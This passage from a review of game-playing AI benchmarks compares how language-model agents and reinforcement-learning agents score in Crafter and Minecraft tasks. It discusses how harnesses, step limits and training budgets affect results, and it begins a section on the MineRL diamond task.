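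Multiplying these percentages wouldn't predict a diamond rate, because each is an average over many items and creatures, most of them unrelated to the route, and each task starts from a prepared situation. *OpenHA* (2025) also argues that MCU can't guarantee a fair and stable success rate because language models generated many of its tasks automatically. OpenHA's own benchmark has nearly 1,000 tasks that people designed and checked.

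Grouping tasks by material makes it hard to tell which ability limits an agent's score. *MineEvolve* (2026) uses 70 MCU tasks in seven groups, including wood, stone, iron and diamond. A lower score for diamond than for wood would show that diamond tasks are harder for an agent, but the cause could be planning, search or control, because the two groups differ in all three.

### Getting to places and finding out what to do

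Moving around is hard for many models even when nothing attacks them and they have nothing to craft. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mine Odyssey* with 180 tasks set in Minecraft copies of 30 real places, including the White House and Midtown Manhattan. The agent has to visit two to twelve named locations in order. It works from screenshots and a map that marks the destinations, and it has to find the doors, stairs and ladders itself.

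GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, completed 50.6%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9%. The two leaders were much closer in partial progress, with GPT-6 Astra reaching 89% of the stops on average and Opus 5.5 reaching 86%. Opus 5.5 must therefore have reached nearly half of the stops in the tasks it failed, compared with about a quarter for GPT-6 Astra. Across all the models, more than half of the failed attempts didn't reach even the first stop.

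Weaker models often get stuck. In the White House, DeepSeek's model found a passage blocked and spent 143 minutes revisiting nearby rooms until it ran out of steps. GPT-6 Astra, which had entered through the same doorway, took a detour around the wall in 2.4 minutes. Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 52% of its turns in stretches where it stayed within one block of the same spot for at least ten turns, often reopening the map or menus. GPT-6 Astra spent 2.7% of its turns this way.

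In these tasks the agent knows where it is going, whereas a player looking for iron doesn't know where to find it and may also have to work out that they need a particular tool first. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a test around such unstated requirements. They started with MCU's 3,382 atomic tasks and used a language model to discard those that depend on rules peculiar to Minecraft, such as the recipe for a piston. From the remaining 1,497 they built 813 small scenes, which human reviewers approved. Each scene involves one to four dependent steps, but the instruction doesn't list them all. The agent has three minutes of game time.

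The filter isn't perfect. The instructions to the language model treat mining diamond ore as common sense, on the grounds that people expect rare materials to lie deeper, but a player couldn't infer from common sense that a stone pickaxe will yield no diamond.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results. The last column shows what its completion rate would be if every step were an independent attempt that succeeded at the average milestone rate.

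| Steps in the task | Milestones reached | Tasks completed | Prediction from milestone rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 32.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 | 55.4% | 20.7% | 17.0% |
| 4 | 53.4% | 12.3% | 8.1% |

From two steps to four, the share of milestones reached hardly changes, while the completion rate falls by almost two thirds. A prediction that treats the steps as independent comes close, though it is only a rough check because they aren't really independent. We would expect most of the decline in completion beyond two steps from a longer chain, even if the model is no worse at any individual step. The drop in the share of milestones between one step and two is different, and may reflect the difficulty of working out the unstated steps.

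More time would probably not have helped much. Opus 4.6 took an average of 73 steps, or about seven seconds of play, to complete the tasks it finished, out of an allowance of 1,800 steps. Tasks that an agent didn't finish early usually stayed unfinished. Memory did matter, as the model completed 23% of the tasks when it could see only the latest picture and 41% when it could also see earlier ones, up to 20 in total. With 50 pictures it completed 38%, perhaps because outdated views misled it.

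### Why agents miss a milestone

Ju and colleagues also had people examine the milestones that Opus 4.6 missed and sort the errors into six types. Navigation failures were the most common. Failures to gather a resource also made up a noticeable share, while executing an action incorrectly and pursuing the wrong goal each accounted for about 10%. These proportions fit the crafting tests, in that misunderstanding the goal was a much smaller problem than getting to the right place. However, the proportions come from short, prepared scenes, and death is likely to matter more on a long trip underground.

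A single label can also hide a sequence of errors. In one of their examples, the agent has to mine coal and trade it to a villager for an iron helmet. It first fails at control, attacking the coal two seconds into the run but not collecting it. It then leaves without noticing or correcting the failure, and later gets lost. The label depends on which of these errors the reviewer considers decisive.

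Ju and colleagues' separate scores for perception, reasoning and action have a related weakness, because a milestone counts towards every ability it requires, and only if the agent reaches it. If an agent works out the right plan but falls into a hole before reaching the milestone, the failure lowers its reasoning score. Opus 4.6 scores 62% for perception, 60% for action and 55% for reasoning, which Ju and colleagues interpret as a sign that models perceive the world better than they reason about it. The scores support the weaker conclusion that Opus 4.6 misses milestones requiring reasoning more often than those requiring perception or action.

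There is still a good case for treating milestones as evidence of ability. The game enforces the order, so an agent that crafts an iron pickaxe from materials it gathered itself must have completed every earlier step in that run. Nobody has to judge how well it played, and an agent is unlikely to complete so many steps by luck. In *MineExplorer*, human judgement broadly agrees with the automatic checks. Reviewers rated the agent's play close to 4 out of 5 on average when it had reached all the milestones, and below 3 when it had reached none.

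In this case, success is much better evidence about an agent's abilities than failure, because an agent needs all the necessary abilities to reach a milestone but can miss it for lack of any one. DreamerV2 and a language-model agent might both fail to make a stone pickaxe, the first because it never learned how and the second because it knew the recipe but couldn't find its way back to the table. They would have the same score but need different improvements. Yang, Nourzad and colleagues (2026), in *COOP²*, raise a similar objection about teams of agents, including in a multiplayer version of Crafter. Measuring only final success doesn't show why a task failed, so they record the agents' plans separately from the actions that carry them out.

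Adding milestones narrows down where an agent fails but doesn't identify the cause. A better way to find the cause is to give the agent one kind of information it may lack and see whether it improves, as Dagan and colleagues did with recipes. Cao and colleagues tested navigation this way. When they displayed the player's coordinates and a small local map, and made the destination markers visible from any distance, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed six percentage points more of the tasks. When they instead painted the route on the ground as a green trail with arrows, it completed slightly fewer than it had without help, and a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, showed no change. Choosing a route can't have been the main obstacle for these two models, since they did no better when the route was given to them.

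## How well do language-model agents do in Crafter?

In November 2024, the best language models on BALROG unlocked about a third of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode. Two years later, the leading model unlocked more than three quarters. In both cases the models received a text description of the game instead of screen images. Their scores depend on what that description contains, how many steps they get and how the harness prompts them.

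### What the model reads

BALROG takes its descriptions from the text wrapper in *SmartPlay*, whose format follows the one that Wu and colleagues devised for SPRING. In an example from Paglieri and colleagues, the player has just started a game:

| Part of the description | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | Health, food, drink and energy, each 9 out of 9 |
| Inventory | Empty |
| In view | Grass one step west, a tree three steps north-west, a cow three steps west |
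| Directly ahead | Grass |

The list gives only the nearest object of each kind, and a direction and a distance don't always determine its exact position. The tree in the example could be two cells west and one north, or one cell west and two north.

The example also doesn't list the achievements already unlocked. BALROG's standard prompt contains the last 16 observations, so an agent that built a table 50 steps ago has no record that the table exists or where it is. The inventory does show which tools the player has.

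*SmartPlay* supplies the rules separately, in a manual extracted from Hafner's Crafter paper, but the manual omits some quantities. According to *SmartPlay*, a table takes two pieces of wood and a furnace takes eight pieces of stone, and neither number is in the manual. GPT-4 consistently tried to build a table from one piece of wood, failed, and then succeeded with two.

BALROG's prompt is shorter, with a phrase describing each of the 17 actions and a list of the 22 achievements. The descriptions give the ingredients for pickaxes and swords, again without quantities, but not for a table or furnace. They also omit which pickaxe each material requires. The missing rules must come from the model's training, from analogy with Minecraft, or from trial and error.

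### SPRING and the first BALROG results

Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model could play Crafter fairly well without training in the game. Their method, SPRING, first has a language model read the source text of Hafner's paper on Crafter and pick out the paragraphs that would help a player. The model then answers four questions about those paragraphs, covering general advice, objects to seek or avoid, objectives, and the requirements for each action. The combined answers serve as a manual.

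GPT-4 answers SPRING's nine questions at every step, using the manual and the last two observations. Each question comes with only the earlier answers it depends on. For example, the question about whether an action's requirements are met includes GPT-4's list of the five best actions. The answer to the last question becomes the move.

Over five episodes, SPRING had a Crafter score of 27.3% and an average return of 12.3, which corresponds to progress of 56% to 60%. The agent ate a cow and drank in every episode but never placed a stone, one of the easiest achievements. Wu and colleagues attribute this to Hafner's paper, which doesn't describe placing stones as useful. A game lasted about 300 steps and at most 500. Each step took nine queries at six cents each, so a 500-step game could cost $270.

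Paglieri and colleagues chose a much simpler harness for BALROG, to compare models rather than prompting methods. The model receives the rules and recent history and replies with its next action. If it names an action that doesn't exist, the harness reports the error and the player does nothing for that step.

GPT-4o came first in Crafter with progress of 33.1%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 90B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored between 30% and 33%. All five models unlocked about seven achievements per episode. Each model played ten episodes, and the standard errors for these five ranged from 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points, so their ranking is unreliable. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, reached 12.7%. Paglieri and colleagues observed that the agents could collect wood, craft, drink and fight, but didn't build shelters against the monsters that appear at night.

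GPT-4o's result is far below SPRING's 56% to 60%, although SPRING used an older model. SPRING's questions and fuller manual probably account for much of the difference.

### Adding the picture

Paglieri and colleagues also tested seven models with a picture of the current screen alongside the text. The picture added information and took none away, yet three of the models scored lower with it:

| Model | Text only | Text and picture |
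|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.7% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30.2% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.9% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 31.7% | 10.0% |

Only the difference in the last row is too large to attribute to chance in ten episodes. BALROG's Crafter page gives Llama 3.2 90B a score of 10.0% with pictures, no better than random play, which averages 10.3%. The exact score is uncertain, because one list in the BALROG paper has no image score below 14.5%. Either way, the model scored less than half as much with pictures as without them.

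Unfamiliar graphics don't seem to have been the main problem. Crafter's flat, tiled graphics might have looked unlike anything the language models had seen in training, so Paglieri and colleagues redrew the game in three dimensions with Minecraft's own models and textures, which are common in pictures online. Six of the seven language models scored lower than with the original graphics, most of them slightly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 12 percentage points.

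Image scores for newer models are scarce. *ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) lists one image entry from the BALROG leaderboard, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March 2025. It scored 37.3%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. The best text scores of late 2026 are much higher, but they come from models more than a year newer, so the gap doesn't measure how much harder it is to play from images. The images contain enough information for good play, since a small agent that Sorokin and colleagues trained on them reaches 84%.

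### The leading models in late 2026

Sorokin and colleagues took their scores from the leaderboard as it stood on 25 November 2026. They list two text entries, both labelled "Max", presumably for the highest reasoning setting:

| Player | Achievements per episode | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.9 | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0 | 68.2% |
| Human experts | 13.9 | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 7.3 | 33.1% |
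| Random play | 2.3 | 10.3% |

The human and random rows are averages of Hafner's success rates. Much smaller models have also improved on the best 2024 results. Sorokin and colleagues used the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B to produce demonstrations for their agents. They give its reference level as 12 achievements per episode, or 55% of the total.

GPT-6 Astra is nearly 14 points above the human average, but the comparison is rough. Hafner's players looked at the screen and could play for up to 10,000 steps, whereas Paglieri and colleagues say a game of Crafter lasts around a thousand turns. The human players also skipped some easy achievements, and without the clearest omissions their average would have been 68%, level with Claude Opus 5.

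It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Astra beats the human experts on the Crafter score, because its progress is consistent with a wide range of scores. Its score would be about 34% if it unlocked the same 17 achievements in nearly every episode and never the other five, and 77% if its success rates were equal for all 22. The human score of 50.5% is within that range.

For the same reason, progress doesn't show which achievements a model misses. GPT-6 Astra misses about five per episode and Claude Opus 5 misses seven. Four of the 22 achievements are collecting iron, collecting diamond, making the iron pickaxe and making the iron sword. An agent that unlocked all the others in every episode would average 18 achievements, more than GPT-6 Astra, without ever mining iron. GPT-6 Astra could therefore score 76.8% whether it collects diamonds often or never. We would need the success rate for each achievement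 to know which.

Leaderboard entries may also use different harnesses. Paglieri and colleagues accept submissions with a longer history or a different prompting strategy, and Sorokin and colleagues caution that the scores they list come from different evaluation protocols.

### How much the harness changes the result

Wu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on this, because they kept GPT-4 and the game the same and varied only the prompts:

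| Manual | Questions at each step | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nine, linked | 12.3 |
| Full | Two: think step by step, then choose | 7.3 |
| Full | Nine, in a single list | 4.3 |
| Full | One: choose an action | 2.4 |
| Descriptions of actions only | Nine, linked | 8.2 |
| None | Nine, linked | 0.5 |

With the full manual but only one question, GPT-4 did little better than random play, which has a return of 2.1. Using nine linked questions instead of one raised its progress from somewhere between 11% and 15% to between 56% and 60%. Without a manual, it did worse than random play. Wu and colleagues expected the model to struggle without one because its training data ended before Crafter's release.

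Putting all nine questions in a single list worked badly because the model's later answers were often inconsistent with its earlier ones. For example, one answer might state that the stone ahead required a wooden pickaxe, but the action chosen later would not take this into account. Each row covers only five episodes, and the results in some rows vary widely, so the order of the middle rows is uncertain, but the difference between the best and worst rows is too large to be affected by this.

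Wu and colleagues also removed one fact from the manual, that making a wooden pickaxe requires a table nearby. The return fell from 12.3 to 9.4. The agent worked out the missing requirement after several failed attempts, but lost time on them.

The return also depends on the model. With the two-question prompt, GPT-4's return was 7.3, while Google's Bard had a return of −0.9 in every episode, which means that the player died without unlocking any achievements. Current models reason at length before they answer, so prompts like SPRING's may help them less than they helped GPT-4.

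Two studies from 2026 use very different harnesses and report scores far below those of the leaderboard's top entries. In *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the playing model can see the full history of the episode and a richer description of its surroundings than BALROG provides, and it has up to 2,000 actions per game. After every ten games, a coding agent examines the records and edits a library of short programs that the playing model can call. In one example, a program for walking to a resource keeps reporting "not found", so the coding agent adds a search of the surrounding area.

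Each run has 200 such practice games, with tests on 30 separate episodes. Huang and colleagues compare this method with four others, one of which does not learn between games. All five finish below 30% progress in Crafter. Three of the other four stopped improving once their accumulated notes or programs exceeded the amount of text the model could take in.

The agents scored lower than GPT-4o did in 2024, even though they had more information than BALROG's agents. This doesn't show that the extra information was harmful, because all the agents in the main comparison used GPT-5.4-mini, a small model. The natural comparison would be with that model's score in BALROG's harness. The study is better evidence about how much text agents generate, since only the agents using its method generated less as practice went on.

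Li and colleagues studied agents that divide the work between a planner model that sets subgoals and an actor model that carries them out. They allowed only 160 actions per game, about half the length of a typical SPRING game. A sapling takes longer than that to bear fruit, so at least one achievement is out of reach. The limit also leaves little time to search for iron. It applies to the total number of model calls as well, so every call to the planner leaves one fewer for actions.

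Playing alone in this setting, four of the actor models have Crafter scores between 3.1% (Qwen3.5-9B) and 5.1% (GPT-5.6-terra). Random play scores 1.6%, but over Hafner's much longer episodes. A reader who compared these figures with BALROG's would conclude that 2026 models can barely play Crafter.

Claude Opus 5 was tested both by Li and colleagues and on BALROG, and its results show why figures from the two tests should not be compared directly. In Li and colleagues' test, its Crafter score is 6.7% and its progress is 28.4%, while its progress on BALROG is 68.2%. The 40-point gap in progress must come from the set-up. The 160-action limit is the most obvious cause, though the prompts and the model's reasoning setting may also contribute.

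The main studies differ in nearly everything that affects a score:

| Study | Models | Length of a game | Test episodes | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Mainly GPT-4 | About 300 steps, at most 500 | 5 | Crafter score and return |
| Paglieri and colleagues | Many | Around 1,000 turns | 10 per model | Progress |
| Huang and colleagues | Mainly GPT-5.4-mini | At most 2,000 actions | 30 in each of three runs | Progress |
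| Li and colleagues | Several from 2026 | At most 160 actions | 1,600 per agent | Crafter score and progress |

*SmartPlay* uses another measure. It counts the achievements unlocked so far at every step and adds up these counts over the whole game, so an agent scores higher by unlocking achievements early and by staying alive. Two versions of GPT-4 reached 26% and 32% of the human score, while no other model exceeded 7%. To work out an agent's progress from its score, we would need to know the step at which it unlocked each achievement and the length of each game.

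Converting progress to the Crafter score would require the success rates for all 22 achievements. Even with those, no formula can correct for the length of the games, because nobody knows what an agent stopped after 160 actions would have done in the next thousand. Researchers would have to run the same model again with a different action limit.

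## Do reinforcement-learning agents do better in Crafter, and is the comparison fair?

Reinforcement-learning agents do better than language-model agents in Crafter if they get enough training. A small reinforcement-learning agent from November 2026 unlocks 19.2 of the 22 achievements per episode, while GPT-6 Astra unlocks 16.9. But the small agent had first trained for a billion steps in Crafter, and GPT-6 Astra has had no reported training in the game. With the one million steps that Hafner's protocol allows, even the best reinforcement-learning agents unlock fewer achievements than GPT-6 Astra.

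### How a world-model agent learns

Many of the strongest trained agents use a world model, a network that learns to predict what will happen next in the game. The best-known example is DreamerV3, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. It learns in a repeating cycle:

1. The agent plays the game and stores its observations, actions and rewards.
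2. The world model trains on these records. It learns to compress each image into a short code and to predict the next code, the reward and whether the episode will continue.
3. Starting from stored moments, the world model generates imagined sequences of play, 16 steps long in DreamerV3. A second network, the critic, estimates the reward that would follow after the sequence ends.
4. A third network, the actor, learns to prefer actions that lead to more reward in these sequences. The agent then returns to the game with the improved actor.

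In the real game, the actor picks each action without first imagining the consequences. The world model helps during training, when the agent can get extra practice from imagined steps. These take more computing but don't count toward Crafter's budget, which covers only real steps. Model-free algorithms such as PPO have no world model and learn only from real steps.

Errors in the world model also affect what the actor learns. Burchi and Timofte found that DreamerV3's reconstructed images could leave out diamonds and skeletons' arrows that were in the originals. In an early version of Dedieu and colleagues' agent, the world model sometimes added wood to the inventory by mistake or let the player plant a sapling without having one.

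### Results after one million steps

The table shows results at Hafner's budget of one million steps, mostly as listed by Dedieu and colleagues. Returns are given as percentages of the maximum return, 22.

| Agent | Game | Return | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, transformer world model | Crafter | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Δ-IRIS, its successor | Crafter | 35.0% | 9.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Crafter | 53.2% | 14.5% |
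| Tuned PPO, 2023 | Crafter | 46.9% | 15.6% |
| Curious Replay, a variant of DreamerV3 | Crafter | – | 19.4% |
| PPO with memory, 2025 | Craftax-Classic | 55.5% | 16.8% |
| Transformer world model, 2025 | Craftax-Classic | 67.4% | 27.9% |
| Human experts | Crafter | 65.0% | 50.5% |

Hafner's original agents each had one million steps, and the best of them, DreamerV2, had a Crafter score of 10.0%. Researchers still use this budget, for example in *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which tests world models that don't reconstruct the image.

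An agent doesn't need a world model to do well in Crafter. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023), Moon, Yeom and colleagues raised PPO's score from 8.2% to 15.6% with a larger network and some changes to how it scales its internal values. In their tests, this put PPO slightly ahead of DreamerV3.

They then tested whether the PPO agent had learned anything about the order of the achievements. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state predicted the next achievement correctly 44.9% of the time, out of 22 possibilities, though usually with low confidence. Their method, achievement distillation, is meant to strengthen this ability. Between rounds of ordinary training, it makes the network's representation of each situation more similar to its representation of the next achievement in that episode. It also matches achievements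 across episodes, so that the network represents making a stone pickaxe in much the same way in every world. The agent unlocked all 22 achievements within the million steps, with about 4% of the parameters of the previous best method.

Dedieu and colleagues leave achievement distillation out of their comparison, arguing that it uses outside knowledge of the hierarchy. Moon and colleagues state that their achievement-distillation agent isn't given the number of achievements or their dependencies, and has to infer from the reward when it has unlocked one. The two positions are partly compatible, because the agent isn't given the hierarchy but the method assumes that one exists, that rewards mark its steps and that the same steps recur in every world. These assumptions all hold in Crafter but not in every game.

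The 2025 world-model agent is the first to pass the human return within a million steps. Dedieu and colleagues started from an agent with a return of 31.9% and raised it to 67.4% (69.7% in the conference version of the paper) with a series of changes. The first change was to train the actor on real as well as imagined play, and to delay the imagined play until the agent had taken 200,000 real steps. When the final agent used imagined play from the start, while its world model was still poor, the return fell to 33.5%.

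Two further changes concern how the world model handles images. It divides each image into 81 patches and adds a patch to its collection only when nothing already there is close enough. It also predicts all the patches of the next image at once instead of one after another. The patches match the squares of Crafter's map, so the agent's design includes a fact about the game's graphics. With larger patches that don't line up with the squares, the return was 45.6%.

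This agent's Crafter score of 27.9% is still far below the human 50.5%, because it rarely unlocks some achievements. The two scores also come from different versions of the game. Craftax-Classic, introduced in *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024), generates maps slightly differently from Crafter and caps the number of zombies, cows and skeletons. When Dedieu and colleagues ran their own version of the tuned PPO agent in Craftax-Classic, its return of 47.4% was close to the original 46.9% in Crafter, but its Crafter score was 10.7% instead of 15.6%. We can't tell how much of that gap comes from the game and how much from the new implementation.

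### Results after ten million steps or more

*Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) presents Δ-IRIS as a method for larger budgets. Its world model encodes what has changed since the previous image, which takes 40 bits per image compared with 160 for IRIS. In July 2025, Burchi and Timofte compared it with DreamerV3 and their own agent, EMERALD, after ten million steps each:

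| Measure | Human experts | DreamerV3, large | Δ-IRIS | EMERALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 78% | 84.2% | 95.3% | 93.7% |
| Iron | 53% | 32.6% | 76.6% | 71.2% |
| Iron pickaxe | 26% | 0% | 0% | 41.5% |
| Diamond | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Eating a home-grown plant | 8% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Progress | 63.2% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| Crafter score | 50.5% | 39.6% | 42.5% | 58.1% |

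The progress figures are averages of the published success rates. All three agents have a higher average success rate than humans, but only EMERALD has a higher Crafter score.

EMERALD makes two changes to DreamerV3's design. It encodes each image as a four-by-four grid that preserves the rough layout of the scene, and it uses a transformer to give the agent a longer memory of earlier steps. The world model predicts the whole grid at once, then revises the parts predicted with the lowest confidence. Both changes affected the score. The agent scored 40.4% with the grid alone and 31.8% with the transformer alone, compared with 34.9% for a medium-sized DreamerV3 with neither.

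Most of EMERALD's lead over Δ-IRIS comes from iron tools. If EMERALD had never made an iron pickaxe or an iron sword, its Crafter score would have been about 41%, slightly below that of Δ-IRIS. Diamonds contribute little, since EMERALD collects a diamond in only about one episode in 200. Even when it has an iron pickaxe, it collects one in roughly one episode in 80, while human players with an iron pickaxe do so in nearly half of theirs. EMERALD still beats the human score because it is more reliable lower in the tool hierarchy.

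An ordinary algorithm can come close to completing the list with far more practice. Matthews and colleagues trained a PPO agent with memory for one billion steps in Craftax-Classic, which took 51 minutes on one graphics processor. The agent reached about 90% of the maximum return, or roughly 20 achievements per episode. It reliably unlocked every achievement except collecting diamonds, which it did somewhat reliably, and eating a home-grown plant, which it almost never did. The speed of the run suggests that the agent received the map's contents as symbols, since the pixel version is about ten times slower. A person playing at the researchers' own pace of five moves per second would need more than six years without a break to take a billion steps.

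### ZeroHero

ZeroHero, a method Sorokin and colleagues published in November 2026, combines imitation of a language model with reinforcement learning. The agents are small language models that start with random weights, so they have no prior training in English or games. They write brief reasoning before each action.

The main Crafter agent has 12.6 million parameters, including the part that processes images. At each step it receives an image of the screen, a list of the achievements it has unlocked, and the notes it wrote at the previous step. It outputs its reasoning, one action and updated notes.

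In the first stage, a much larger language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, plays Crafter, and the small agent learns to reproduce its responses. The larger model gets a text description of the surroundings and a record of recent events, neither of which the small agent receives. Sorokin and colleagues use the game's true state to clean up the recorded reasoning and notes before training. After training on about 4.4 million of these decisions, the small agent averages 8.96 achievements per episode.

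In the second stage, the agent plays for itself in 2,048 worlds at once and learns from Crafter's reward through PPO. Two additions keep its language from degenerating. One penalises the agent when its wording moves too far from what it learned in the first stage, and the other periodically trains it again on the larger model's examples. In a text version of the agent, 72% of responses contained the action marker more than once after 29 million steps of plain PPO, compared with 3% for an agent trained with the additions for 16 million steps. The additions also raised the text agent's average from 14.3 to 15.4 achievements during training. Nobody has measured whether the reasoning makes sense, so the score isn't evidence that the agent reasons well in words.

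The image agent improved quickly at first and then slowly:

| Decisions in the second stage | Achievements per episode | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 40.7% |
| 50 million | 18.48 | 84.0% |
| 100 million | 18.92 | 86.0% |
| 1 billion | 19.19 | 87.2% |

Each figure comes from 128 worlds, with three rounds of random sampling. The first 50 million decisions added 9.5 achievements, while the next 950 million added only 0.7.

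ZeroHero collected diamonds in more than 25% of episodes only after 55.4 million decisions. Near 100 million, its success rate was 29.45%, more than twice the human rate and about 60 times EMERALD's. EMERALD trained for only ten million steps, which may explain much of its difficulty with diamonds. Of the three achievements that ZeroHero still missed per episode on average at 100 million decisions, diamonds accounted for about 0.7.

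ZeroHero's average of 19.19 achievements also guarantees a Crafter score of at least about 61%. The score would be that low only if the agent unlocked 19 achievements in every episode, one in 19% of episodes and the other two never. ZeroHero therefore beats both EMERALD and the human experts on that measure. It isn't clearly better than the PPO agent that Matthews and colleagues trained two years earlier for a billion steps, with no demonstrations and no language. However, that agent played Craftax-Classic and probably didn't have to interpret images.

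### How the conditions differ

ZeroHero's 18.48 achievements after 50 million decisions are 1.6 more than GPT-6 Astra's 16.90, and its best result is 2.3 more. But the two played under very different conditions, as did the other agents and the human experts:

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra | Transformer world model, 2025 | EMERALD | ZeroHero, image version | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience in the game | No reported training | 1 million steps | 10 million steps | 4.4 million demonstrated decisions, then 50 million to 1 billion of its own | Several hours of practice |
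| Prior knowledge | Broad, from text | Size of the map squares in the image | None | None, but it imitates a language model | Broad |
| Reward used for learning | None | The game's | The game's | The game's, plus the language model's examples | None |
| Input | Text | Image | Image | Image, list of unlocked achievements, own notes | Image |
| Written instructions | Actions and achievements | None | None | None | The game's instructions |
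| Step limit | Around 1,000 | 10,000 by default | 10,000 by default | Unclear | 10,000 |
| Main measure | Progress, 76.8% | Return, 67.4%; Crafter score, 27.9% | Crafter score, 58.1% | Progress, 84.0% to 87.2% | Crafter score, 50.5% |
| Computing for training | Unclear | About 13 hours, on eight H100 processors | About 4.3 days on one RTX 3090 | One processor, time unclear | – |

(The time for EMERALD follows from its reported speed of 27 steps per second.)

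GPT-6 Astra gets text as input, so it doesn't have to recognise objects in a picture, but the text leaves out some of what an image shows. ZeroHero also has the advantage of seeing a list of its unlocked achievements, which is useful when the score counts each one only once.

ZeroHero began by copying Qwen, a language model that could already play, whereas PPO and EMERALD had to find out by chance that a table requires wood. ZeroHero's own network started untrained, but its training drew on what Qwen had learned from text. The 50 million decisions therefore understate how many it would need to reach the same level from reward alone.

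A higher step limit also gives an agent more time to search for diamonds or wait for a sapling to ripen, if it stays alive.

The text version of ZeroHero comes closest to matching GPT-6 Astra's conditions. It receives the BALROG instructions, a text description and up to four earlier observations and actions. It has five million parameters and, after 50 million steps of reinforcement learning, averages 15.03 achievements. Claude Opus 5 averages about the same (15.00), but GPT-6 Astra averages almost two more, so a small trained agent doesn't beat the leading language model in every version of the comparison. The gap between the text and image agents doesn't show that images are the better input, because the image agent is also larger, keeps notes and learned from about 200 times as many demonstrated decisions.

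### What each comparison can answer

ZeroHero's result could mean that the Crafter score measures practice. If a network with 12.6 million parameters can beat a frontier model, a high score can't require broad intelligence. The best evidence is that the same network more than doubled its achievements by playing. Size seems to matter little, since text agents with 5, 10 and 50 million parameters all averaged between 8.6 and 8.7 achievements after imitation alone.

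But scores also differ between agents with the same amount of practice. After one million steps, agents' Crafter scores range from under 7% to almost 28%. After ten million, EMERALD scores 58% and a medium-sized DreamerV3 scores 35%. When the number of training steps is fixed, the score measures how well an algorithm learns from experience.

More training does not always help. The full version of Craftax has nine floors, 65 achievements and many new creatures and items. PPO agents learned most of its basic achievements in a billion steps but made no progress on the harder ones, and Matthews and colleagues found that training for ten billion steps barely improved the result.

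The other reading is that playing without practice is harder and more informative. GPT-6 Astra has only the prompt, the events of the current game and whatever it learned elsewhere. It can use the same general abilities to write software or play a different game, while ZeroHero's Crafter agent can only play Crafter. Sorokin and colleagues had to train separate agents for online shopping and household tasks.

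This argument correctly identifies why the untrained result is interesting, but a model that hasn't practiced the game can still have relevant knowledge. BALROG gives the model a list of the achievements, and the model was almost certainly trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft. Its score is evidence of general ability only to the extent that this knowledge doesn't explain it.

The two readings are compatible, because a trained agent's score and an untrained agent's score answer different questions:

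| Comparison | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Trained agents after one million steps | Which algorithm learns most from little experience? |
| Trained agents after ten million steps or more | How well can an agent made for Crafter eventually play? |
| ZeroHero before and after reinforcement learning | How much does practice add to imitation? |
| Untrained language models in the same harness | Which model plays best without training in the game? |
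| ZeroHero and GPT-6 Astra | Which would someone who only wants to play Crafter choose? |

The last comparison is fair for that narrow purpose if the user can supply the inputs each agent needs. It is not a fair test of which system is more capable in general, or of which learns faster, since GPT-6 Astra had no chance to learn from practice.

A more useful comparison is how much practice a trained agent needs to match GPT-6 Astra's progress of 76.8%. The agent by Dedieu and colleagues has a return of 67.4% after one million steps, which corresponds to progress of between 67% and 72%. After ten million steps, Δ-IRIS is at 77.5% and EMERALD at 80.2%. Agents that learn from reward without demonstrations therefore need between one and ten million steps to match GPT-6 Astra's untrained play, or between two and 23 days of continuous play at five moves per second. This estimate is rough, because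 the agents differ in their input and in how long their games last. It also doesn't show whether an agent can collect diamonds, since Δ-IRIS reaches about the same progress as GPT-6 Astra without ever making the iron pickaxe they require.

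## How do trained policies reach the diamond in Minecraft?

Researchers have trained policies to get diamonds in three main ways. Baker and colleagues' agent imitated people and then practised in the game, DreamerV3 learned from practice alone, and Dreamer 4 practised inside a learned model of the game. The share of episodes with a diamond ranges from 0.4% to almost 20%, but the agents faced such different versions of the task that we can't use these figures to rank the methods.

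### MineRL and its competition

The diamond became the standard goal through a data set and a competition. *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019) provided recordings of human play with more than 60 million pairs of game state and action. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) then invited teams to use these recordings to train agents for the ObtainDiamond task.

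The agent starts in a random place with no items and has to get one diamond. An episode ends when the agent succeeds, dies or reaches 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes of play. The agent sees an image of 64 by 64 pixels and a list of the relevant items it holds. It moves and turns much as a human player does, but crafts or smelts an item with a single action.

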